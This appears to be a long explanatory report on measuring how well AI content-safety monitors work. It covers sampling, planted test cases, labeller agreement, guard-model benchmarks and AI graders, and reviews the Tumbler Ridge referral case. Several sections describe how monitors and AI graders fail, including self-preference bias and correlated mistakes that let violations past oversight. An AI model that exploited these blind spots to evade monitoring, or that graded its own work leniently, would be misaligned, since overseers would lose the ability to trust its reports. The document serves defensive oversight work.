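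estimated share of misses = Σ (*N*ₕ ÷ *N*) × *p*ₕ

Here *N*ₕ is the number of conversations in band *h*, *N* is the number in all bands, and *p*ₕ is the share of misses in that band's sample. The score only affects which conversations people review. People still judge what counts as a violation, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Wei and colleagues found that stratifying comments from six Reddit forums reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. Pinterest gives each post its own chance of selection, based on its views and risk score. Its samples contain six to eleven times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

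The method works badly for violations that the monitor scored as safe. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just under the threshold and contain 120 of the misses, while the other 979,170 contain 40. Reviewers label 1,500 from each band. They find about 18 misses in the high-scoring band, which gives a fair estimate of 120, plus or minus about 55. They will almost certainly find none in the low-scoring band. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 1,500 labels is consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.2%, or nearly 2,000 misses in a band of that size. Recall could therefore be as low as 29%, a weaker lower bound than the 46% from labeling 3,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random.

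If the reviewers find a miss in the low-scoring band, that conversation stands for 653 others like it, and the recall estimate falls from about 88% to 52%. Dobi and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in a simulation. Choosing posts in proportion to their risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Choosing them in proportion to the fourth power of the score, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, made the margin 2.9 times wider than using the score itself did.

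Wei and colleagues divide the labels among the bands in proportion to *N*ₕσₕ, where σₕ is the standard deviation within the band, √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). In the example, about 85% of the labels would go to the low-scoring band, because it is enormous even though it has few misses per thousand items. Since σₕ isn't known in advance, Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample. If the pilot found no misses in a band, the formula would give that band no more labels, so they add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each band's count.

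An overseer should check how many of the labeled conversations the monitor had rated safe. Sorting conversations by a different model's score also helps, since that model will probably miss different violations.

### Working back from flags to the base rate

A company could calculate how many violations it missed by subtracting the ones it caught from the total in its traffic, but it doesn't know that total. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The standard solution is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

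Write φ for the share of conversations that the monitor flags, π for the true base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Flags come from violations that the monitor catches and harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

φ = *r*π + *f*(1 − π)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives φ − *f* = π(*r* − *f*), so

π = (φ − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the example, the monitor flags 1.083% of conversations. The correction gives (0.01083 − 0.01) ÷ (0.84 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true base rate of 0.1%.

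The answer depends on the recall figure being right. Harsh and colleagues found that the model with 84% recall overall caught everything in one test set and only 55% in another. Suppose real users' violations resemble the harder set. The monitor then catches 550 of the 1,000 violations and flags 10,540 conversations. A company that still assumes 84% recall will calculate a base rate of 0.065%, or about 650 violations. When it checks its flags and finds 550 real ones, it will conclude that it caught about 84% of the violations. This doesn't confirm the recall figure, because the company used that figure to calculate the total of 650.

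An error in the false-positive rate distorts the corrected count even more when violations are rare. If the company assumes a rate of 1%, the correction gives an estimate of about minus 200 violations when the true rate is 0.9%, and about 2,200 when it is 1.1%. Edwards and colleagues treat a negative estimate as a sign that the error rates may come from a different population or be based on faulty knowledge.

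Their example shows how uncertain the corrected estimate can be. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's false-positive rate, which was estimated from just 32 uninfected people.

A company that has checked a sample of its flags can avoid the subtraction. If about 840 flags are correct, dividing by a recall of 0.84 gives an estimate of 1,000 violations. This estimate is much less sensitive to the false-positive rate, but it will still be wrong if the recall figure is wrong. Pinterest estimates its labeller's error rates on posts from the same random sample as its main measurement, so that the rates apply to that content. It applies the correction once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches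 about a tenth of the measured share of violations. For the monitor in the example, the false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of the flagged share.

### Planting cases with known answers

An overseer can write test violations and see whether the monitor catches them, instead of searching for rare real ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

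The person writing the test cases starts from the written rule and lists the ways someone might break it: in one message or over several evenings, in text or in an uploaded file, and in each language the service supports. For each violation, they also write a similar but harmless case. For example, they might pair a conversation in which someone plans an attack on an office building with one in which a novelist asks similar questions. People agree on the right answer for both cases before testing the monitor on either.

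Planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the object sat at an impossible angle or no attacker would put it there, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of images inside bags. The chatbot equivalent of an unrealistic image would be an account with no history that opens with a blunt request for a bomb recipe. Planted violations should appear among ordinary questions, with the typing errors and changes of subject that real users produce.

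Every planted violation tests recall directly, so the overseer needs far fewer cases than with random sampling. If true recall is 84%, 100 cases measure it to within about 7 percentage points, 400 to within 4, and 1,000 to within about 2. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 84% to 74%, the overseer needs roughly 260 cases from before the drop and 260 from after it. Each combination of rule and language needs its own set, so covering five rules in ten languages with 100 cases per set takes 5,000 cases. The harmless twins test whether the monitor can make difficult distinctions, but they are much harder than ordinary traffic, so they will overstate the everyday false-positive rate.

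**Keeping tests secret.** The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that screeners did worse when outside contractors took over these tests from local TSA staff at 40 airports. Some of the local testers had been government employees whom screeners might recognise, and officials at seven of ten airports said they had trouble finding anonymous testers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the TSA's own test data had probably overstated screeners' performance.

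Developers can train a classifier on the test cases or tune its threshold until it passes. Someone outside the development team should therefore write the cases and send them through accounts that look ordinary. The developers should see the scores, but the text of only those cases that the overseer has retired. A few people must have the full list of cases so that they can stop the company from reporting an invented attacker to the police.

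Planted cases can also go into human reviewers' queues, where they may improve performance as well as measure it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which people missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did, because they became more willing to answer that no target was present. At a precision of 8%, only 8 in 100 flagged conversations contain a violation, so their reviewers may develop the same habit.

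According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), the TSA replaced planted images that nearly everyone caught and reassessed those that screeners often missed, in case they were unrealistically hard. Replacing images keeps the test useful but also changes the score, so a company should keep a fixed core of cases for comparison over time and add new ones alongside. It should also record where the test did not run. The TSA had turned off the planted images on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible, and in 2013 nearly 14% of airports submitted no results. Its undercover tests led to recommendations, but headquarters neither required airports to carry them out nor tracked whether they had.

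A planted image tests one person looking at one screen, not the equipment or the procedures. Screeners at the European airport caught 88% of planted images. In 2015, undercover government auditors, who also tested the equipment and procedures, got weapons and fake explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, as Zenko recounts. When auditors repeated the exercise in 2017, the failure rate was around 80%, according to an ABC News source cited by Fortune (2017). Because the countries and tests differ, the gap between these figures does not measure how much planted images overstate screeners' performance. But the contrast is a good reason to send at least some planted conversations through the whole process, from the first classifier to the final decision on the account.

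Riz à Porta and colleagues expect planted images to overstate the detection of real threats but still consider them useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on them also do better in certification tests. The same probably holds for content monitors. Planted cases can show that one version is better than another, or that recall is lower in Turkish than in English. They are less reliable for estimating recall in real use, because they cover only what the people who wrote them imagined. If nobody thought of a user who spreads a plan over three weeks and two accounts, no case will test for it. Random samples of unflagged traffic don't have this limit, so each miss found in them should become a model for new planted cases. The TSA later improved its undercover tests, though GAO still found that it needed to base more of them on an assessment of the risks.

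### What to watch

No single method covers every kind of error, so an overseer needs several measures side by side.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Mistake it catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall by rule, language and user group | Planted cases for each, checked against random samples of unflagged traffic | A good average hides a rule or language in which the monitor misses most violations |
| False-positive rate by rule, language and user group | Labels on a random sample of flags, plus the amount of traffic from each group | The monitor flags one group's harmless conversations far more often than others' |
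| Coverage | Share of traffic that the monitor reads, by product and type of customer | The company reports high recall while some of its traffic goes unread |
| Time to action | Time from the first violating message to the flag, and from the flag to a decision, including the slowest tenth | The monitor is right, but nobody acts until after the harm |
| Change over time | All of the above each week, next to the dates of changes to rules, thresholds and models | A monitor that worked at launch has got worse, or an update has broken it |

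Breaking down the rates by language and type of conversation matters because averages can hide large differences. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 violations are in English and the monitor catches 810 of them, but only 30 of the 100 in other languages. Overall recall is 84%, but recall outside English is 30%. False alarm rates can be just as uneven. If 20,000 of the harmless conversations come from people writing fiction and the monitor flags 15% of those, the overall false alarm rate can still be 1% if it flags 0.7% of the rest.

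Separate samples for every group would be expensive. Pinterest draws one random sample a day and stores details of each post, such as where people saw it and in which country, so that staff can break down the same labels in many ways. Small groups still get few labels, and the company may not know which group a user belongs to, or may have good reason not to record it.

Precision alone is a poor measure of change, because it rises and falls with the base rate. If violations in the example fell by half, to 500, the same monitor's precision would drop from 8% to 4%.

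Watching many groups at once also produces false alerts by chance. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each group has a 2.5% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one is about 40% with 20 groups and 92% with 100. When Pinterest's system raises an alert, staff rerun the labelling on the same posts and send the ones that most affected the result to experts before accepting that anything has changed.

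Agarwal and colleagues also recommend that each check have three possible results: a problem, no problem found, and too little data to tell. The company should decide what counts as too little data before it sees the results. A check of 50 unflagged Thai conversations that finds no misses has too little data, because by the rule of three up to 6% of the unflagged Thai traffic could still be violations.

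## Deciding which judgements were right

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate all compare a monitor's judgements with reference labels, and the people who write those labels make mistakes too. Suppose a test contains 500 violations and 500 harmless conversations, and the labellers mislabel a tenth of each group. A perfect monitor would score only 90% recall, because it would not flag the 50 harmless conversations that the labellers called violations.

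### How people make a reference label

Labelling starts with written guidance on how the rule applies to particular kinds of case. For example, a rule that forbids planning violence but exempts fiction doesn't make clear how to judge a thriller writer who says the story is invented but keeps asking about a real building. The guidance might say that the exemption ends when the user asks for facts about real people that no reader of the novel would need. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes such guides, which the company calls taxonomies. They list signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and describe good and bad replies. Outside clinicians review the guides.

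At least two people then label each conversation separately, without seeing the monitor's verdict, because it might sway them. They decide whether the conversation broke the rule in force at the time, not whether the user went on to hurt anyone, because a user can break the rule while writing a novel, or plan an attack without typing anything that breaks it.

The company should also set a rule for disputes before labelling begins. A third labeller can break the tie, a specialist can decide, or the conversation can stay labelled "disputed" because the guidance doesn't cover it. Whoever settles a dispute should add the case to the guidance as an example. The company should keep the original labels, because a majority vote makes a close call look the same as an obvious one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each item by whether one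 sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least 80 of the 100 agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items sampled, but every item still has a single majority label. The dataset may contain more hard cases than most, because researchers use it to study disagreement.

### Measuring agreement

Two labellers who agree on 90% of conversations sound reliable. But if each flags only 10% of them, most of that agreement comes from harmless conversations that nobody would flag. Out of 100 conversations, their labels look like this:

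| | Labeller B flags | Labeller B passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Labeller A flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **Labeller A passes** | 5 | 85 |

Fifteen conversations received at least one flag, and the labellers agreed on five of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller flagged 10% at random. They would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

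The gap widens as violations become rarer. If each labeller flags one conversation in a thousand and they agree on 99.9% of all conversations, kappa is only 0.5, and each labeller disagrees with half of the other's flags. A company that reports agreement should therefore publish the four counts, or at least kappa, and should measure it on a sample with many borderline cases.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had rated more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental-health situations as desirable or undesirable. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair". OpenAI published only this raw figure and did not report how many replies the clinicians rated undesirable, so readers can't calculate kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If each clinician rated half the replies undesirable, kappa would be between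 0.42 and 0.54. If each rated a fifth undesirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The clinicians were also judging the chatbot's replies, not whether a user was in danger, so the figures don't show how well experts would agree on whether a flag was correct.

Disagreement of this size makes it hard to detect small differences between two systems. OpenAI's automated evaluation rated an updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. An increase that large would probably still appear with different clinicians, but a later rise from 92% to 94% might not.

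### What a public benchmark measures

Outsiders can rarely label a company's real traffic, so they test monitors on public datasets. Harsh and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the 84% recall in the earlier example, tested 14 monitoring models (often called guard models) on 79,331 English prompts. They drew these from four datasets, keeping prompts about violence, hate, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and false health claims. About 55% of the prompts counted as unsafe.

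Alibaba's Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had the best recall, catching 83.97% of unsafe prompts. The two largest models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard (20 billion), caught only 33% and 25%. The paper describes an "inverse correlation" between size and recall, but the correlation it reports is slightly positive and not statistically significant (*r* = 0.21, *p* = 0.48), so size did not predict recall among these 14 models. Recall also varied by subject, averaging 78% for suicide and self-harm and 43% for threats.

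Harsh and colleagues describe recall as the critical measure because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. But a program that flags everything has perfect recall. Because more than half the prompts in this benchmark are unsafe, such a program would also beat eight of the 14 models on F1, a common score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

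Qwen Guard's settings show how higher recall brings more false positives. The model sorts prompts into safe, unsafe and controversial, and it reaches 84% recall only when "controversial" counts as unsafe. The table shows false-positive rates calculated from the published recall and precision, then applied to the 1,000,000 conversations used earlier, of which 1,000 are violations.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Violations caught | False alarms |
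| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | 84% | 46% | 840 | about 460,000 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as safe | 47% | 7% | about 470 | about 69,000 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | about 250 | about 72,000 |

In the benchmark, 84% recall came with a false-positive rate of 46%, compared with 1% in the earlier example. Counting "controversial" as unsafe catches about 370 more violations but adds about 390,000 false alarms, or more than 1,000 for each extra violation. Qwen Guard still looks like the better monitor, since it catches nearly twice as many violations as GPT-OSS Safeguard at about the same false-positive rate. Ranking the monitors by recall alone wouldn't show how much of Qwen Guard's lead comes from this advantage and how much from a looser setting.

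How much recall matters depends on what happens after the monitor flags something. In the first tier of a monitor like OpenAI's, a flag only triggers a slower check, so high recall is worth many false alarms. Even there, a classifier that flagged nearly half of all traffic would save little work. A 46% false-positive rate would be indefensible for a monitor that closes accounts by itself.

About 85% of the benchmark's prompts, including every harmless one, came from a dataset whose labels rest on an automated toxicity score. Harsh and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe, so for most of the benchmark, recall measures how often one automated monitor agrees with another. More than half of the harmless prompts scored between 0.4 and 0.5, far closer to the cut-off than requests about recipes or homework would, so Qwen Guard would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use. When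 the researchers moved the cut-off to 0.7, Qwen Guard's answers stayed the same, but its recall rose from 84% to 92% and its precision fell from 69% to 34%.

### Testing against particular rules

GuardBench, published in 2024 by Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez, tested 13 models on 40 datasets. Harsh and colleagues note that Bassani and Sanchez acknowledged there is no generally accepted classification of unsafe content. A model's average score across the datasets therefore mixes many different ideas of what counts as a violation.

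Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, started from the rules instead. They collected more than 150 real policies, from sources such as social media platforms, employers, bar associations and the EU, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules. They used language models with few safety restrictions to write examples that broke each rule, then generated a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each example. The dataset has more than 100,000 items, and they tested 19 guard models on it.

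Three of those models also appear in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. Their recall shows how little one test can reveal about another:

| Model | Harsh and colleagues, all subjects | Kang and colleagues, online communities | Same test, finance | Same test, EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 74% | 88% | 77% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 60% | 61% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 45% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

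Llama Guard 4 trails ShieldGemma on one benchmark and beats it easily on the other. It scored 4% on the EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI. That does not necessarily make it a bad monitor, because its developers may never have meant it to detect breaches of that law. A company choosing a monitor needs the score for its own rules, so GuardSet-X's results for each policy are more useful than a single average. Newer versions are not always better. On rules from the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%.

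GuardSet-X has its own weakness, because each label depends on a language model having followed its instructions. If the model wrote an unconvincing example of insider trading, a monitor that reasonably passed it would be counted as having missed a violation. People would have to check a sample of items against the rules to estimate how often this happens.

Scores on any public test may fail to carry over to real traffic for other reasons. A high base rate inflates precision on these tests. Most test items are short and self-contained, unlike a plan that emerges over several evenings. Harsh and colleagues tested only English, so their scores don't apply to Thai.

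Developers also train monitors on material that closely resembles the tests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained a guard model on the training portions of four public datasets and tested it on nine benchmarks, which included the test portions of all four. This is normal practice, but it measures performance on a style of writing the model has already seen. A company can use a public benchmark to shortlist monitors, but to choose among them it needs a private test built from its own rules, its languages and, where it is allowed to read them, its users' conversations.

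### When AI systems do the grading

A language model can grade the monitor's judgements to save people reading time. This grader may be closely related to the monitor, and the monitor may be closely related to the chatbot, as when Anthropic uses Claude models to check Claude's replies. Most research on whether such relationships distort the grades concerns medical, coding and exam questions rather than content moderation.

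Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that a computer program can mark, so the right answer was not in doubt. Twelve models graded one another's work and their own. The researchers compared how often each model passed its own failed work with how often it passed failed work from unrelated models. On coding problems, most of the models were more lenient with their own work. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was much smaller and was statistically clear for only two models.

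Criteria that call for judgement leave more room for bias. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five AI judges did, after adjustment for its general strictness. Criteria about referring people to emergency care were among the most affected. If the same holds for monitors, a model checking its own company's chatbot might be too forgiving when the chatbot handles a crisis badly.

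Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found the pattern in newer models. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

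Comparing ranks for the same answer is fairer than counting wins. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges usually ranked them first too. The comparison can't show which judge was right, because the doctors' review was unfinished. A judge that differed from the other seven could have detected a real strength that they missed.

The bias seems to be largely caused by style. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors' names, the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 positions, so the judges had not needed the names to favour their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements, which they or other models had picked from a shared list, instead of prose. With authorship hidden, self-preference disappeared. When the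 researchers added labels, models gave higher scores to sets labelled with their own name and lower scores to the rest, even when the labels were false.

An overseer can remove much of this bias by having the grader label each conversation from scratch, without seeing the monitor's verdict, explanation or name. The grader can still favour replies from a related chatbot, because it has to read them to label the conversation. For conversations with such replies, the overseer should use a person or a grader from another developer. A different model from the same developer is unlikely to solve the problem. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own developer's models by an average of 1.27 positions, about as much as they favoured their own answers, though that average included the judge's own answers.

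### When two systems make the same mistakes

An impartial grader can still misjudge the same conversations as the monitor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models are in their mistakes, using a formula modelled on Cohen's kappa. It takes the agreement between the models, subtracts what their accuracy alone would produce, and scales the rest so that 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Nine models judged 39 others' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

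Part of that correlation arises because better models both resemble the judges more and deserve higher scores. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

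Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same in two public collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but these results suggest that a second capable model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

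The effect on oversight is easy to calculate. Suppose two monitors each miss a share *q* of violations, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0 and together they miss 1%. If *ρ* is 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 violations, 55 get past both monitors instead of 10.

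Correlated mistakes also make a monitor look better than it is when an AI system grades it. If we leave false alarms aside, a grader that recognises 84% of violations will recognise 840 out of 1,000. If the monitor with 84% recall makes its mistakes independently of the grader, it will have flagged 706 of those 840, which gives the correct recall of 84%. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, it will have flagged 773, and its recall will appear to be 92%. The company would then report that the monitor misses 8% of violations when it actually misses 16%, and grading more conversations would not correct the error.

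Kohli measured how large the correlation is in practice. Nine models from seven developers each labelled the 1,000 sentence pairs described above. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For this panel, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

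Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models. That comparison probably favours people, because the majority vote of human labellers also defined the right answer. The models are no longer the newest, and they judged sentence pairs rather than threats, so a company should measure the correlation on its own cases instead of using 0.39.

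### Reducing shared mistakes

Several obvious remedies did little. Choosing judges from different developers barely helped in Kohli's test, where each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, including Claude with Google's Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, excluding one method that gave unstable results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Switching to the vendors' more expensive models left the errors correlated.

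Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote by a panel of five models from different families reduced self-preference bias but did not remove it. They also reduced it by dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed. An overseer of a monitor should be wary of doing the same, because disagreements may occur in the cases where the rule is unclear and users most need a correct decision. Rewriting the guidance for those cases would be better.

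Giving the second checker different information or a different method is more promising. If the monitor reads messages one at a time, the checker could read the whole account history, which would show the thriller writer's shift from plot to floor plans. For rules about the order of events, a logic program can keep track of the sequence where a language model loses track. These approaches should make shared mistakes less likely, though none of these studies tested them on content monitors. Human checkers are the best-supported alternative. An overseer can test any remedy by having people label a few hundred hard cases and recalculating the correlation.

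An AI grader can still help people choose what to read, because where it disagrees with the monitor, at least one of them is wrong. It can also compare two versions of a monitor on the same conversations, as long as neither version is more closely related to the grader. Agreement between the grader and the monitor is much weaker evidence of a correct judgement than disagreement is of an error, so people still have to read some of the conversations that both passed.

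Using a model as a judge may only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate recall. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut that number by more than half. This limit would apply to a grader built on the same model as the monitor, but a large, slow model grading a small, fast classifier could avoid it.

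### Explanations that a monitor gives for its verdicts

Some monitors write a short explanation for each verdict, but an explanation can persuade a reviewer that the verdict was right without describing what produced it. The guard model built by Liu and colleagues produces verdicts and explanations separately. One model decides whether a conversation is harmful, using internal calculations that nobody can read. When an auditor asks for reasons, a second, smaller model writes them from the conversation and those calculations.

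An AI grader found 86% to 88% of these explanations acceptable, depending on the size of the guard model. People who checked 386 of the explanations agreed with the grader on acceptability about 95% of the time. But when the researchers trained a version of the smaller model that saw only the conversation, not the decision process, the grader still accepted 84% of its explanations. Most of what makes an explanation acceptable can therefore come from the conversation alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful without reflecting the real cause of the verdict, and give an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

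A reviewer can test a monitor's explanation by changing the conversation. If the explanation for flagging the thriller writer is that the conversation names a real office building, the reviewer can replace the name with an invented one and run the monitor again, several times if its verdicts vary. If the monitor still flags the conversation, something else must support the flag, such as a question about guards' shifts, and the reviewer can change that next.

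## Checking human review and reports to the police

After a monitor flags an account, company staff may have to decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or report the user to the police. They can decide wrongly even when the flag was right. In the best-known case, OpenAI's monitor flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and in February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

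### Tumbler Ridge, decision by decision

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account that month. OpenAI did not alert the police because the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning".

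On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and attacked the nearby school (The Independent, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured. She then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

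Most of what is known about events inside OpenAI in June 2025 comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which other outlets retell differently. They agree that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that management decided against it. The Next Web (2026) adds that some of the employees had recommended a report and that leadership overruled them. Fortune (2026) reports that the group itself decided not to alert the police. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, but O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement.

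The Lethbridge Herald (2026) reports that an RCMP spokesman called the Journal's headline "somewhat misleading". The headline said that staff had "raised alarms", but he pointed out that they had done so only within the company.

An overseer would need to know which version is true. If the reviewers all agreed, the fault is most likely in the standard they applied. If managers overruled them, the overseer also has to ask who did so, why, and whether anyone recorded the reasons.

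The monitor worked on the first account. It flagged the account eight months before the attack, and people read the conversations. The dispute is about what they concluded and the standard they used. The second account is a separate failure, and monitoring may have failed there too. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays an allegation of violent exchanges with ChatGPT in the months before the attack.

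Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health, and to prevent the killings they would have had to act on a warning about someone who, as far as OpenAI could see, had stated no plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless apologised in a letter for not alerting them. Reuters' *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police* (2026) dates the letter to 23 April. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has since sued the company.

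### How the referral standard changed

OpenAI's stated threshold in June 2025 was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The reviewers took this to require signs of planning. Under the newer criteria, reviewers can find such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The policy still uses the words "imminent and credible", but reviewers now need less evidence to conclude that they apply, a change that someone comparing only the headline standard would miss. OpenAI also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases.

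O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. That conclusion is easy to reach now that the account's owner is known to have killed eight people. A fairer test would remove the identifying details from the June conversations, mix them with 40 similar cases in which nobody came to harm, and give all 41 to reviewers who don't know which is which. If the reviewers refer the Tumbler Ridge account and only three others, the criteria help them distinguish it from most similar cases, but if they refer it along with 35 others, it was included only because they referred nearly everything.

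The letter doesn't say when the criteria changed. OpenAI wrote it 16 days after the attack and said it had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so at least some of that work came before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force by, say, December, then rereading the accounts banned under the old criteria might have led OpenAI to report this one to the police in time. A dated record of rule changes would show when the looser criteria took effect.

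*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the new protocols. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said Altman had agreed to the review. A company that loosens its referral standard should do this kind of review without being asked, starting with the users it banned most recently, and publish how many cases it reopened and how many it then referred.

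David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called OpenAI's commitments "cold comfort" for the town and asked for a national minimum threshold for reporting, according to Global News. A common minimum would stop each company from choosing its own, but whoever set it would still have to weigh the risk of missing dangerous people against the risk of reporting harmless ones.

### What a looser standard gains and costs

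Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 of them belong to people planning an attack. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical when the people a company is looking for are rare.

| | Stricter standard | Looser standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users planning an attack whom the company refers | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Other users whom the company refers | 50 | 800 |
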